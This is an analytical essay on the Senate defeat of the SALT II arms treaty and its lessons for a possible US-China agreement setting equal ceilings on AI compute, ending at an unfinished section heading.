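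The administration said that the ban sacrificed nothing because the missiles would not be ready before it expired. Luttwak answered that the administration had deliberately scheduled them that way, and that the United States could have had them by 1980. Lehman wanted land-based cruise missiles in Europe to free some 600 fighter-bombers from nuclear duty. Even if Luttwak was right about the schedule, the missiles were delayed by only one or two years.

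The critics had better reason to worry about what would happen when the protocol expired. In a joint statement signed at Vienna, both governments agreed to resolve the protocol's issues in the next round of talks. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have asked for an extension, and a president who wanted another treaty might have found it hard to refuse. Croker similarly concluded that the United States, having conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, would find it very difficult to reverse that position later. Both points support Rowny's warning about precedents, though NATO's December 1979 decision to station cruise missiles in Europe suggests that Washington did not intend to extend the ban.

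### How the United States watched

SALT II gave neither country the right to inspect the other's bases. Each relied on "national technical means", its own satellites, listening posts, ships and aircraft. The treaty forbade both sides to interfere with these or deliberately hide weapons from them, and it banned covers over silos that would impede monitoring.

Moynihan described three main American sources of intelligence on Soviet missiles. Satellites photographed Soviet territory in such detail that technicians talked of seeing a golf ball on a green. Listening posts picked up telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends during a test so that its designers can see how it is performing. Ships in the Pacific observed the warheads coming down and recorded the pattern in which they landed.

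Several of these sources had been compromised or lost. Soviet agents had bought information about one major satellite system by 1975 and the operating manual for another by 1978, which could help Moscow hide things from the satellites. In early 1979 the Iranian revolution cost the United States its listening posts in northern Iran, which had monitored launches from the test range near the Aral Sea. Satellites could not easily replace the posts, which were close enough to pick up signals from early in a missile's flight. In June someone in the White House told the *New York Times* about a similar station in Norway. According to Moynihan, the leak was meant to reassure people who favoured the treaty, but it put that station at risk too.

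After losing the Iranian posts, the United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers from above, but it was harder to measure what a new missile could do. SALT II limited missiles' capabilities much more tightly than SALT I had. For example, each side could introduce only one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 per cent. Photographs could help with length and diameter, but analysts needed test data to estimate throw-weight that closely.

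### Encrypted signals and counting rules

The Soviet Union could also deny the United States this data by encrypting it. The treaty permitted encryption but prohibited it "whenever such denial impedes verification". This left each side to decide which of its own signals the other needed. If the United States complained about a signal, it might reveal which signals it could intercept and how it used them. The clause gave Washington grounds to protest but would have been difficult to enforce.

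The rules for MIRVs were much better. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the treaty counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as MIRVed, even if it carried a single warhead. It also counted every ICBM launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet areas where silos for missiles with and without MIRVs looked alike, as a MIRV launcher. Where there was doubt, these rules overcounted Soviet MIRVed missiles.

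The limits on warheads per missile worked in a similar way. The treaty banned flight tests in which a missile made the manoeuvres for releasing more warheads than its limit, even if it released nothing. The Soviet Union could still have secretly fitted extra warheads to its missiles, but its commanders would then have relied on an arrangement that nobody had tested in flight.

### What counted as adequate

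The administration claimed only that verification was "adequate", not that it could catch every violation. Carter told Congress that the United States would discover any violation that might affect the strategic balance "in time to respond fully and effectively". Seignious similarly said that the United States could detect any violation that posed a significant military risk.

Toon, the ambassador who had withheld judgement on the treaty, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the loss of the Iranian posts was one reason for his doubts. After secret briefings in Washington, he accepted that no militarily significant violation could go undetected. His earlier doubts make him a more persuasive witness, but the public could not examine the briefings that had changed his mind.

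Opponents demanded a higher standard. Luttwak wanted reliable checking of the treaty's provisions generally, and he reported that CIA director Stansfield Turner had told Congress this would take five years. Toon's conclusion and Luttwak's account of Turner could both be right, because the United States could be unsure about many details and still be confident of noticing a large violation.

Nitze told the Senate intelligence committee that SALT II did not define clearly enough what it permitted, so there was no firm basis for judging compliance. The experience of SALT I supported him. The United States had tried to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with much larger ones, but the Soviets put the powerful SS-19 into slightly enlarged silos. American intelligence noticed, and the State Department protested. Moscow answered that nothing in the agreement prohibited the change,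 and Moynihan conceded that "nothing did". The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Moscow deliberately left terms undefined when they affected weapons it was about to test. SALT II closed the gap that allowed the SS-19 by defining a heavy missile, but its rule on encryption left another.

Whether the official standard was good enough depends partly on how much the treaty achieved. Brown expected the Soviet Union to have 9,500 nuclear weapons in 1985 with the treaty and at least 13,000 without it. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have had to hide at least 3,500 warheads, or 350 fully loaded SS-18s, before the United States was as badly off as with no treaty, and it could hardly have done that unseen. Lehman estimated that the treaty would prevent only 80 additional ICBMs with MIRVs, in which case a much smaller violation could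 have cancelled the benefit.

The promise to respond "in time" also depended on how fast the United States could act. The MX was years away, but the United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads and deployed it with three. Adding four more to each of the 550 missiles would have added 2,200 warheads without new missiles or silos, provided enough suitable warheads were ready.

Rejecting the treaty would not have made Soviet forces easier to watch, because Moscow could then have encrypted every test and covered its silos without breaking any agreement. Opponents could answer that the Senate should hold out for better terms, and START later did allow inspections at missile bases and ban most encryption of test signals. But as of 1979, the Soviet Union had never let American inspectors into its missile bases.

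### How much each complaint proved

The omissions gave some direct support to the charge of inferiority, because every uncounted Soviet weapon made the real balance worse for the United States than the ceilings suggested. But the effect was modest. If each of 325 Backfires carried two missiles, they would have added 650 weapons, about 7 per cent of Brown's forecast for 1985, and many of the bombers would have belonged to the navy or been needed against Europe. The Backfire made an existing case a little stronger but could not have made the United States inferior by itself.

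The complaint about verification was a separate objection, because it would apply even to a treaty that favoured the United States. It therefore did little to show that SALT II conceded superiority. Opponents would also have had to show that the Soviet Union could cheat on a large scale without being noticed, but they mostly showed that small or technical violations would be hard to prove.

The later disputes were mainly of that kind. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, when Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, he accused the Soviet Union of encrypting test data, exceeding the ceiling on launchers and bombers, and deploying a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25. American intelligence had found the SS-25 without difficulty. Moscow claimed it was only a modernised version of an older missile, and checking that claim depended on measurements such as throw-weight,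 for which analysts needed the test signals.

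## How the treaty failed in the Senate

Thirty-four senators could defeat the treaty, even if their reasons differed. One might object to its terms on heavy missiles, another to its verification provisions, and a third to how little it cut arsenals.

Alan Cranston, the deputy leader of the Senate Democrats, counted likely votes in the spring of 1979, while negotiators were still settling the last details. According to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, he found 40 senators strongly for the treaty, ten leaning towards it, 20 undecided, ten probably against and 20 firmly opposed. If those who were leaning voted that way, supporters needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators to approve the treaty, while opponents needed four to block it. John Glenn, a Democrat from Ohio, thought 30 or 35 of his colleagues could still go either way.

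### Votes lost before the signing

In 1977, the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke as Carter's chief negotiator by only 58 votes to 40. The RAND analyst Alan Platt (1982) points out in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* that the 40 votes against Warnke were six more than opponents would need to defeat a treaty. Some of those senators may have objected only to Warnke, whom critics considered too soft on Moscow, but the vote showed that Carter would have little room for mistakes.

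Platt blames the treaty's failure largely on political mistakes, most of which the administration made before the signing. His best example is its treatment of Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, who might have brought eight to ten moderate Republicans with him. Baker had taken a risk for Carter in 1978 by voting for the Panama Canal treaties, yet Carter campaigned that year for Baker's Democratic opponent, who was attacking Baker for that vote. In the spring of 1979 Baker offered to act as an "honest broker" between the White House and doubtful senators, and the administration declined. *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* reported that Baker and Jackson both predicted in May that the Senate would amend the treaty or send it back for more negotiations.

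Glenn favoured arms control but wanted to be sure that the United States could detect cheating. In November 1977 he asked for a simple table showing how well it could monitor each type of weapon. The reply came the following June from a middle-level official, without endorsement from the President or the Joint Chiefs. Then the loss of the Iranian listening posts gave him a more serious reason to doubt that cheating could be detected.

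Baker, Jackson and Glenn all eventually opposed the treaty. Better treatment might not have changed this, and Platt concedes that Baker, who wanted to run for president in 1980, might have voted no anyway. But the administration had too few votes to spare to risk alienating them.

The Carter administration tried much harder with Jackson. Vance promised to meet Jackson's arms control subcommittee every two weeks, and the proposal for deep cuts that Vance took to Moscow in March 1977 included several of Jackson's ideas. Platt thinks the effort was wasted and that the proposal did harm because critics could compare every later version of the treaty with it. The effort was still understandable, given Cranston's remark to Time that "if Jackson was for it, there would be no contest."

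In a speech in June, shortly before Carter left for Vienna, Jackson accused him of appeasement. The administration's best argument was that the United States would be worse off without the treaty. Jackson said that accepting, for that reason, a treaty that favoured the Soviet Union was appeasement in its purest form. Carter probably lost few votes directly because of the speech, since everyone already counted Jackson as an opponent. But it made a later compromise with Jackson very unlikely, and it showed other Democrats that they could oppose their own president on the issue.

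### Critics on the left

The hearings opened in the second week of July. Vance warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee against trying to improve the terms, saying that the United States could not "realistically expect" to shift them further in its own favour, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. push in Senate*. By the second day, both liberals and conservatives were attacking the treaty. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* reports that the administration told the liberals that Moscow had refused deeper reductions, but that more might come in SALT III, the next round of talks.

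Platt names five senators who might have been expected to support the treaty but came to doubt that it achieved enough: Mark Hatfield, George McGovern, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, William Proxmire and Adlai Stevenson. If all five had voted no along with the 30 senators Cranston had counted as opposed or probably opposed, the treaty could have won at most 65 votes, two short of the 67 it needed.

Moynihan objected that the negotiations had become a reason to build weapons. In *The SALT Process*, his *New Yorker* essay of November 1979, he described how Brown defended an arms control treaty on 11 July with charts that showed only improvements and additions to the two nuclear forces. According to the charts, each country's ability to destroy hardened targets would roughly triple by 1990. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, then told the committee that each side had added about 3,000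 warheads since 1972 and that the new treaty would still allow large increases. For Perry, the good news was that SALT II established a "process" that might lead to real reductions later.

Moynihan was not reassured. He noted that Nixon had asked for new weapons within weeks of returning from Moscow in 1972, and that Carter had come home from Vienna and praised the treaty for allowing the MX. He said the Soviet Union was expanding its forces, and now the United States was doing the same and "using the treaty as an argument for doing so".

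This complicates one of Platt's main criticisms. He thinks the administration should have presented the treaty as vital to preventing nuclear war, but it often described SALT II as a modest step towards something better. He says this drew attention to the treaty's faults and lost it support from senators such as Moynihan. But Moynihan's essay suggests that grander claims would have made him more suspicious. He complained that every administration since Kennedy's had praised its arms control agreements in much the same terms, and he thought Perry's candid testimony was perhaps the best case anyone had made for the treaty.

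McGovern was easier to satisfy because the declaration he wanted did not require Moscow to reopen the treaty. It called for deeper cuts in SALT III, and the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously accepted it on 1 November. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), McGovern said he would vote for SALT II only if the Senate attached the declaration.

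### The price in defence spending

Centrist votes were harder to win. Kissinger told the Senate in the summer that he could support ratification only if Congress and the President committed to a larger defence programme. Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia who was highly influential among his colleagues on military matters, made the same demand.

Carter had promised in 1976 to cut the defence budget by $5 billion to $7 billion. By 1979, according to the historian Matthew Oyos, he was seeking increases of 3 per cent a year after inflation for five years. Nunn wanted 5 per cent. In December Carter announced a five-year programme with average growth of more than 4.5 per cent, which was most of what Nunn had asked for.

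In the spring the administration had insisted that defence increases and the treaty were separate questions. One official statement, in the Office of the Historian's *119. Editorial Note*, claimed that "all the increases we plan" would be needed even without SALT. That claim is hard to reconcile with the larger increases that followed Nunn's demand, although Carter could also point to the Soviet build-up.

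The bargain weakened the charge that the treaty was to blame for American decline. If the treaty's limits had prevented the United States from keeping up, more money could not have solved the problem. Nunn's position was closer to the administration's, that the military balance was getting worse and the treaty was tolerable if the country did more to correct that.

But the defense spending meant to win Nunn's vote could lose votes on the left. When Carter announced his plan for the MX in September, the Federation of American Scientists, which had long campaigned for arms control, called it an "arms-control disaster" and said SALT had brought on the decision. The administration needed both Nunn and McGovern, but Nunn wanted the kind of spending that McGovern wanted arms control to prevent.

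### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

On 30 August Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 men in Cuba. Church supported the treaty but faced a difficult re-election in conservative Idaho. He soon said that the Senate would not approve SALT II while the troops remained.

Moscow replied that the soldiers were there to train Cubans and had been on the island since 1962. Carter first called the situation unacceptable, but he failed to get the brigade removed. On 1 October, he announced closer surveillance of Cuba and more American military exercises in the region, and asked the Senate to approve the treaty anyway.

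The brigade had nothing to do with the nuclear balance. Its few thousand soldiers had no means of crossing the sea and could not threaten the United States. Their presence also did not support Nitze's theory that growing nuclear strength made the Soviet Union bolder, because American officials came to accept that Soviet troops had probably been in Cuba since the early 1960s, when the United States had clear nuclear superiority.

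Politically, however, the dispute was very damaging. Carter looked weak when he accepted what he had called unacceptable, and the dispute took up much of September, when the committee could have been finishing its work. Oyos judges that it hurt the treaty "for a time", though the lasting harm probably came from the delay.

### What the polls measured

Public support for the treaty had fallen sharply before the brigade became news. Platt collected the main surveys. NBC News and the Associated Press asked people whether they favoured or opposed "this new SALT agreement". Gallup asked whether the Senate should ratify the treaty and reported the answers of people it considered informed.

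| Poll | Date | In favour | Opposed | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC/Associated Press | April 1979 | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| NBC/Associated Press | July 1979 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| NBC/Associated Press | September 1979 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Gallup, informed respondents | March 1979 | 27% | 9% | 9% |
| Gallup, informed respondents | March 1980 | 26% | 26% | 9% |

In the NBC surveys, support fell by 22 points between April and July and by another seven by September. The Soviet brigade in Cuba can explain only the smaller drop. The larger one came as the two governments finished and signed the treaty and its opponents stepped up their campaign.

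Gallup's figures add up to 45 per cent in 1979 and 61 per cent in 1980, so they appear to be shares of everyone interviewed. If so, the share of informed supporters stayed about the same while the share of informed opponents almost trebled, and opponents made up nearly all the growth in the informed public.

Poll results also depended on how the question was worded. In March 1977, 77 per cent told the Harris poll that they would favour a new agreement limiting both countries' nuclear warheads and missiles. Between 67 and 80 per cent gave similar answers over the next two years, even as support for SALT II itself was collapsing. A Harris poll after the 1980 election found that 64 per cent agreed with Reagan that the treaty "should be scrapped" and talks started again. But the question named Reagan, who had just been elected, and offered the prospect of another agreement, which probably raised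 the number who agreed.

Some evidence suggests that the inferiority charge had an effect. In a July 1978 ABC News-Harris poll, more people said the United States needed to be as strong as the Soviet Union than said it needed to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 per cent wanted it to be stronger and 43 per cent thought equality was enough. A treaty with equal ceilings could not have satisfied that 49 per cent, no matter how well its terms protected American silos.

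Few people can have been judging those terms in any detail, since a March 1979 poll for the Committee on the Present Danger found that a large majority knew nothing of substance about them. Platt reports that in 1977 and 1978, doubt that Carter's negotiators would protect American interests influenced opinion more than anything else, including views about the two countries' relative strength. For many voters, then, the charge may have worked mainly by confirming their existing distrust of Carter.

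### The committees and the nineteen senators

In late October the treaty's prospects seemed to improve. Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* that it had cleared what might be its last major obstacle in the Foreign Relations Committee. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, said he was inclined to support it and predicted a vote before the end of the year. According to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*, Byrd had met Brezhnev in July to explain how the Senate would handle the treaty. The committee approved the treaty in November and sent it to the full Senate.

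The timetable then slipped because the Senate was busy with a tax on oil companies' profits and the Armed Services Committee wanted a week or so to study five-year projections of military spending. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* reported Byrd's view that the debate was unlikely to start before the Senate adjourned on 21 December, and that the final vote might come months into 1980. The defence bargain caused part of the delay, because senators who had demanded more spending wanted to see the figures before they voted.

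The same article described a leaked draft report by Armed Services Committee staff that sharply criticized the treaty. The draft had no official status, but aides to senators who opposed the treaty claimed that a majority of the committee's 17 members would endorse it. The final report was at least as critical. Rowny told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that it listed more than a dozen serious errors that the committee wanted corrected. The committee could not stop the treaty, because the Foreign Relations Committee had jurisdiction over it, but the Armed Services Committee's judgement gave undecided senators a respectable reason to vote no.

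A letter to Carter from 19 senators is better evidence of where the treaty stood. Carter (1979) replied on 17 December in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*. The senators were 11 Republicans and eight Democrats, including Nunn. They praised the defence programme but raised concerns about the treaty's terms, the shift in the military balance and Soviet behaviour.

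Carter had therefore met most of Nunn's demand on spending and still did not have his vote. This may have been ordinary bargaining, since senators who had won one concession had reason to ask for more. The letter also asked for talks, and Carter proposed to begin them soon. But he answered the concerns about the terms only by saying that the committees had examined them in depth.

### Afghanistan, and whether the treaty could have passed

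Ten days after Carter's reply, Soviet troops seized Kabul. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay consideration of the treaty. He did not withdraw it, though some accounts say he did. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents on SALT II notes that his administration spent much of 1980 discussing whether and how to revive it.

The treaty's defenders have often said that the Senate would have approved it if not for Soviet behaviour abroad. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger argued that it failed because it was bad for American security. Both explanations are partly right, but the vote counts do not support the defenders' confidence that it would otherwise have passed.

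Rowny thought the treaty had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. He put its support at about 55 votes, only five more than Cranston had counted as favourable or leaning that way in the spring. Rowny opposed the treaty and was recalling events years later, so his figure may be low. If it was right, and none of the 19 senators who wrote to Carter was among the 55, the treaty needed 12 of those 19 to reach the required 67 votes.

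That would have been difficult but not impossible. The Panama Canal treaties had passed in 1978 with one vote to spare, even though most polls showed the public against them. The eight Democrats among the 19 had some reason to help their president once he had agreed to spend more on defence. But he would still have needed at least four of the Republicans, without help from Baker, in an election year. Oyos thinks ratification was "too close to call" when the invasion settled the matter. That seems a little generous, since the treaty was probably more likely to fail than to pass, at least without further conditions.

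Gallup's results also suggest that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did little to change public opinion about the treaty. Among informed respondents, supporters and opponents were about equal in number both in September 1979, before the invasion, and in March 1980, after it. The invasion mattered more in the Senate, where few undecided members would have wanted to be seen rewarding Moscow by voting for the treaty.

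Brzezinski blamed the treaty's failure on earlier Soviet actions. He said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", the region where Ethiopia, with Soviet and Cuban help, had defeated Somalia in early 1978. But in 1981 he also said that the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if the two sides had finished it eight to twelve months earlier. That would still have been after the fighting in the Ogaden, so by his account the fighting alone did not cause the treaty to fail.

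His second remark is more convincing. Negotiators had come close to agreement in autumn 1977. Platt blames the delay partly on Carter's opening demand for deep cuts, and Oyos estimates that Soviet displeasure over American recognition of China delayed the treaty by another three to four months. An earlier treaty would have reached the Senate before the loss of the Iranian listening posts, the dispute over Cuba and the worst of Carter's unpopularity.

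The inferiority charge did not defeat SALT II by itself, because Nunn and others like him were still willing to negotiate in December. But it helped make more defence spending a condition of their support, and the bargaining over that spending delayed the treaty until it was too late to ratify it.

### Keeping limits the Senate had not approved

Reagan criticised SALT in the 1980 campaign and beat Carter easily. The Office of the Historian's *252. Editorial Note* records that when the two men met on 20 November, Carter listed the advantages of honouring the treaty's terms. Reagan never asked the Senate to approve the treaty, but he broadly kept to its limits until 1986, several months after it would have expired.

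Reagan had little legal reason to comply with SALT II. A government that has signed a treaty is supposed to avoid defeating its purpose while deciding whether to ratify it, but Reagan could have ended that obligation by announcing that the United States would not join. Carter had promised in 1980 to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Reagan later adopted a similar policy.

In February 1979 the Federation of American Scientists had predicted that both countries might observe the treaty without ratifying it. They were already keeping to an unratified limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. The Federation argued that SALT II would be just as easy to observe because it barred little that either government wanted to do. Some critics on the left called the treaty a sham for the same reason.

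That explains much of the restraint, but the limits did affect American forces. In 1985 a new Trident submarine would have put the United States over the ceiling of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, and Reagan chose to dismantle an older submarine to stay within it.

Reagan's decision to keep to the treaty's limits weakens the claim that they held the United States back. Dozens of members of the Committee on the Present Danger held posts in his administration, and Congress strongly supported his build-up of American forces. If his administration had believed that the limits favoured Moscow, it could have dropped them in 1981. It presumably kept them because the Soviet Union was better placed to add missiles and warheads quickly, as Brown had argued in 1979.

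Opponents could reply that informal observance differed from ratification. Reagan could abandon the limits at any time, and the Senate had not endorsed a Soviet right to 308 heavy missiles. Congress was also voting for large increases in defence spending, so the complacency that Nitze had feared did not set in. These are fair points about precedent and complacency, but they are not evidence that the limits themselves harmed the United States.

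Because the treaty was never ratified, it never came into force, and Moscow had no obligation to give up the 254 launchers and bombers it had above the final ceiling.

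## What a compute parity deal with China would be, and who would oppose it

SALT II's final ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle weapons and left the United States room to build. An equal ceiling on AI compute would probably do the opposite, because the United States has several times as much compute as China. Opponents of a compute deal could therefore object that it would take away an American lead, which is a simpler argument than the one SALT II's opponents had to make, that equal numbers could hide American inferiority.

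### Equal ceilings and the alternatives

Under a compute parity deal, the United States and China would accept equal ceilings on their total AI compute, like the overall ceiling in SALT II. AI chips differ greatly in speed, so negotiators would need a common unit, such as the processing power of one H100, a widely used chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip half as fast would count as half a unit.

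Negotiators would also have to decide how to assign compute to each country. Counting it by location would miss any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, raised this problem in a May 2026 report. According to Fudan University's summary, the report warned that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap with American models to a few months, partly by using compute overseas. Counting compute by ownership would treat an American-owned data centre in Asia as American even if a Chinese company rented all of it.

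Three other kinds of agreement are easily confused with parity. One is a fixed unequal ratio, such as five units of compute for the United States to one for China. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of this kind, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain each. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

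Under a mutual pause, both countries would stop developing more advanced AI for a time without agreeing on any ratio of compute. Each would keep its chips and could buy more unless the agreement prohibited it. The United States would therefore keep its lead in compute and could use it when the pause ended.

A safety dialogue requires much less. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as "not a negotiation at all". Officials would tell each other how they assess particular risks and what they do to reduce them. They might reach understandings short of formal commitments, as President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping did in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

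### What an equal ceiling would require

Nobody has an exact count of either country's compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) catalogued large AI computing clusters worldwide and estimated that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. The catalogue covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners had good reasons not to publicise their chips. Both countries have also built a great deal since. The five-to-one ratio is therefore rough, but it would have to be off by more than a factor of five for China to be ahead.

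The level of the ceiling would matter as much as its equality. If the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, an equal ceiling could have very different effects depending on its level.

| Ceiling for each country | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| 15 units, the Chinese level | Must cut by 80 per cent | Cannot grow |
| 45 units, halfway between | Must cut by 40 per cent | Can triple |
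| 75 units, the American level | Cannot grow | Can grow fivefold |
| 150 units, twice the American level | Can double | Can grow tenfold |

A ceiling at the Chinese level would mean shutting down most American AI data centres, and it is hard to imagine any president proposing that. A ceiling at the American level would require no cuts. If Chinese compute doubled every year, China would take about two years and four months to reach the ceiling, and the United States would gradually lose its lead because it could not add compute. A ceiling at twice the American level would let both countries build for some time, so it would do little to slow AI development.

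In 1972 Kissinger doubted that Congress would pay to build up to an equal ceiling. China's difficulty would be getting the chips. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips, and President Donald Trump has said that he wants China to have only older ones. If those restrictions continued under a parity deal, China might have a legal right to 75 units but be unable to acquire them for years. Washington could defend such a deal at home by pointing out that the American lead would last. For the same reason, Beijing would probably ask for access to chips as part of the deal.

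### Giving up a lead

Jackson's 1972 amendment called for a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels inferior to the Soviet Union's. Equal ceilings on compute would pass that test, at least if compute is what gets measured. A senator who wanted to reject the deal would need a stricter standard.

Several likely opponents in Washington already want the United States to stay ahead in AI. In November 2025 Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, proposed a Senate resolution on maintaining American "primacy in artificial intelligence", according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). The following month the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, endorsed the goal of "technological preeminence" in the government's National Security Strategy (CNAS, 2025). John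 Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in September 2026 that Congress could place guardrails around the worst threats without "in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", as *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) reported.

In the terms of the SALT debate, these are demands for superiority. An equal ceiling can't meet them unless it is so high, or chips are so hard for China to get, that China would stay behind anyway. Opponents of a compute deal would therefore have a much easier case to make than opponents of SALT II did in 1979. Nitze needed projections of warheads and surviving throw-weight to argue that the United States was falling behind, while a critic of compute parity would need only the current totals and a belief that the United States should keep its lead.

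How much the United States would give up depends on what would happen without a deal, which is also what Van Cleave and the Nixon administration disagreed about in 1972. If China is going to catch up anyway, an equal ceiling would give up a lead that the United States would soon lose, and it might stop China from overtaking the United States. If the United States would otherwise pull further ahead, it would be giving up more than its current lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the United States still has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

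Both sides found support for their position in R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) wrote that R1 matched the performance of recent American models such as OpenAI's o1, and concluded that the rational American response was to collaborate with China rather than race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to R1 that January by arguing for tighter controls on chips. He wrote that millions of advanced chips would make China a second AI superpower, and that China could not keep up without them, which might for a time leave the United States and its allies as the only countries with the most powerful systems.

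A parity deal would aim for the outcome Amodei wanted to avoid. He has since become much more worried about the speed of AI development. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. But a person can want a slower race and still want to win it, so a call to slow down should not be counted as support for equal ceilings.

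### What the existing proposals ask for

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that, instead of setting equal national ceilings, banned anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

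The draft therefore holds both countries to the same limit on training models, but the United States could still own five times as many chips and use them to run existing models for many more people. A critic could not easily say that the draft put the United States behind China, but could say that it made the American advantage in chips useless where it mattered most, because extra chips would no longer produce a more capable model.

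Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who had argued against a race in a 2025 article, discuss how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026). They argue that China will not accept terms that put it "permanently in second place", and think the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Their view of what China will accept rules out a permanent ratio in America's favour, but it doesn't commit them to parity. The two countries might instead begin at five to one and move towards equality over ten years, for example, or agree to a short pause.

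China's past statements give their premise some support. In 2020 Washington wanted China to join US-Russian nuclear arms talks, although China had far fewer weapons. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, answered that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. He knew Washington would refuse, so the offer was partly a debating point, but his objection to freezing a large gap was serious and would apply equally to chips. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength.

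Governments do sometimes accept unequal limits for a time, as the United States did in SALT I. China might accept less compute for a few years if it thought its engineers could do more with each chip, or if it expected to renegotiate from a stronger position. Its leaders would then have to defend the agreement against critics at home who, like Jackson, objected to unequal limits.

The threat of throttling is harder to judge. American control of advanced chips gives Washington leverage today, but using it encourages China to make its own chips. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," Trump said in November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he is right, the United States could get better terms now than in a few years, but a president who expected the American lead to last would see no reason to hurry.

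### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump began the autumn opposed to limits on AI. At the United Nations on 22 September, he said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle a technology he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to enikos.gr's account of a *Politico* report. A week earlier he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

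He nevertheless agreed to keep talking. After Xi visited the White House on 24 September, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, though the word usually means AI that far surpasses human ability. The two leaders also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

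Even that modest step requires considerable preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. McGuire thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

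Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. The programme he described would not have limited either side's compute.

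Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This extended the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military uses, although each side has a lot of room to decide which actions count as "major".

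The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He had recently dismissed guardrails altogether, and he gave no terms or timetable for these. His other remarks at the briefing make a compute ceiling seem unlikely. He urged American communities to accept new data centres and said he would not let American companies build them abroad, which would concentrate more compute in the United States. Bessent said that Washington would restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

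### The opponents in Congress

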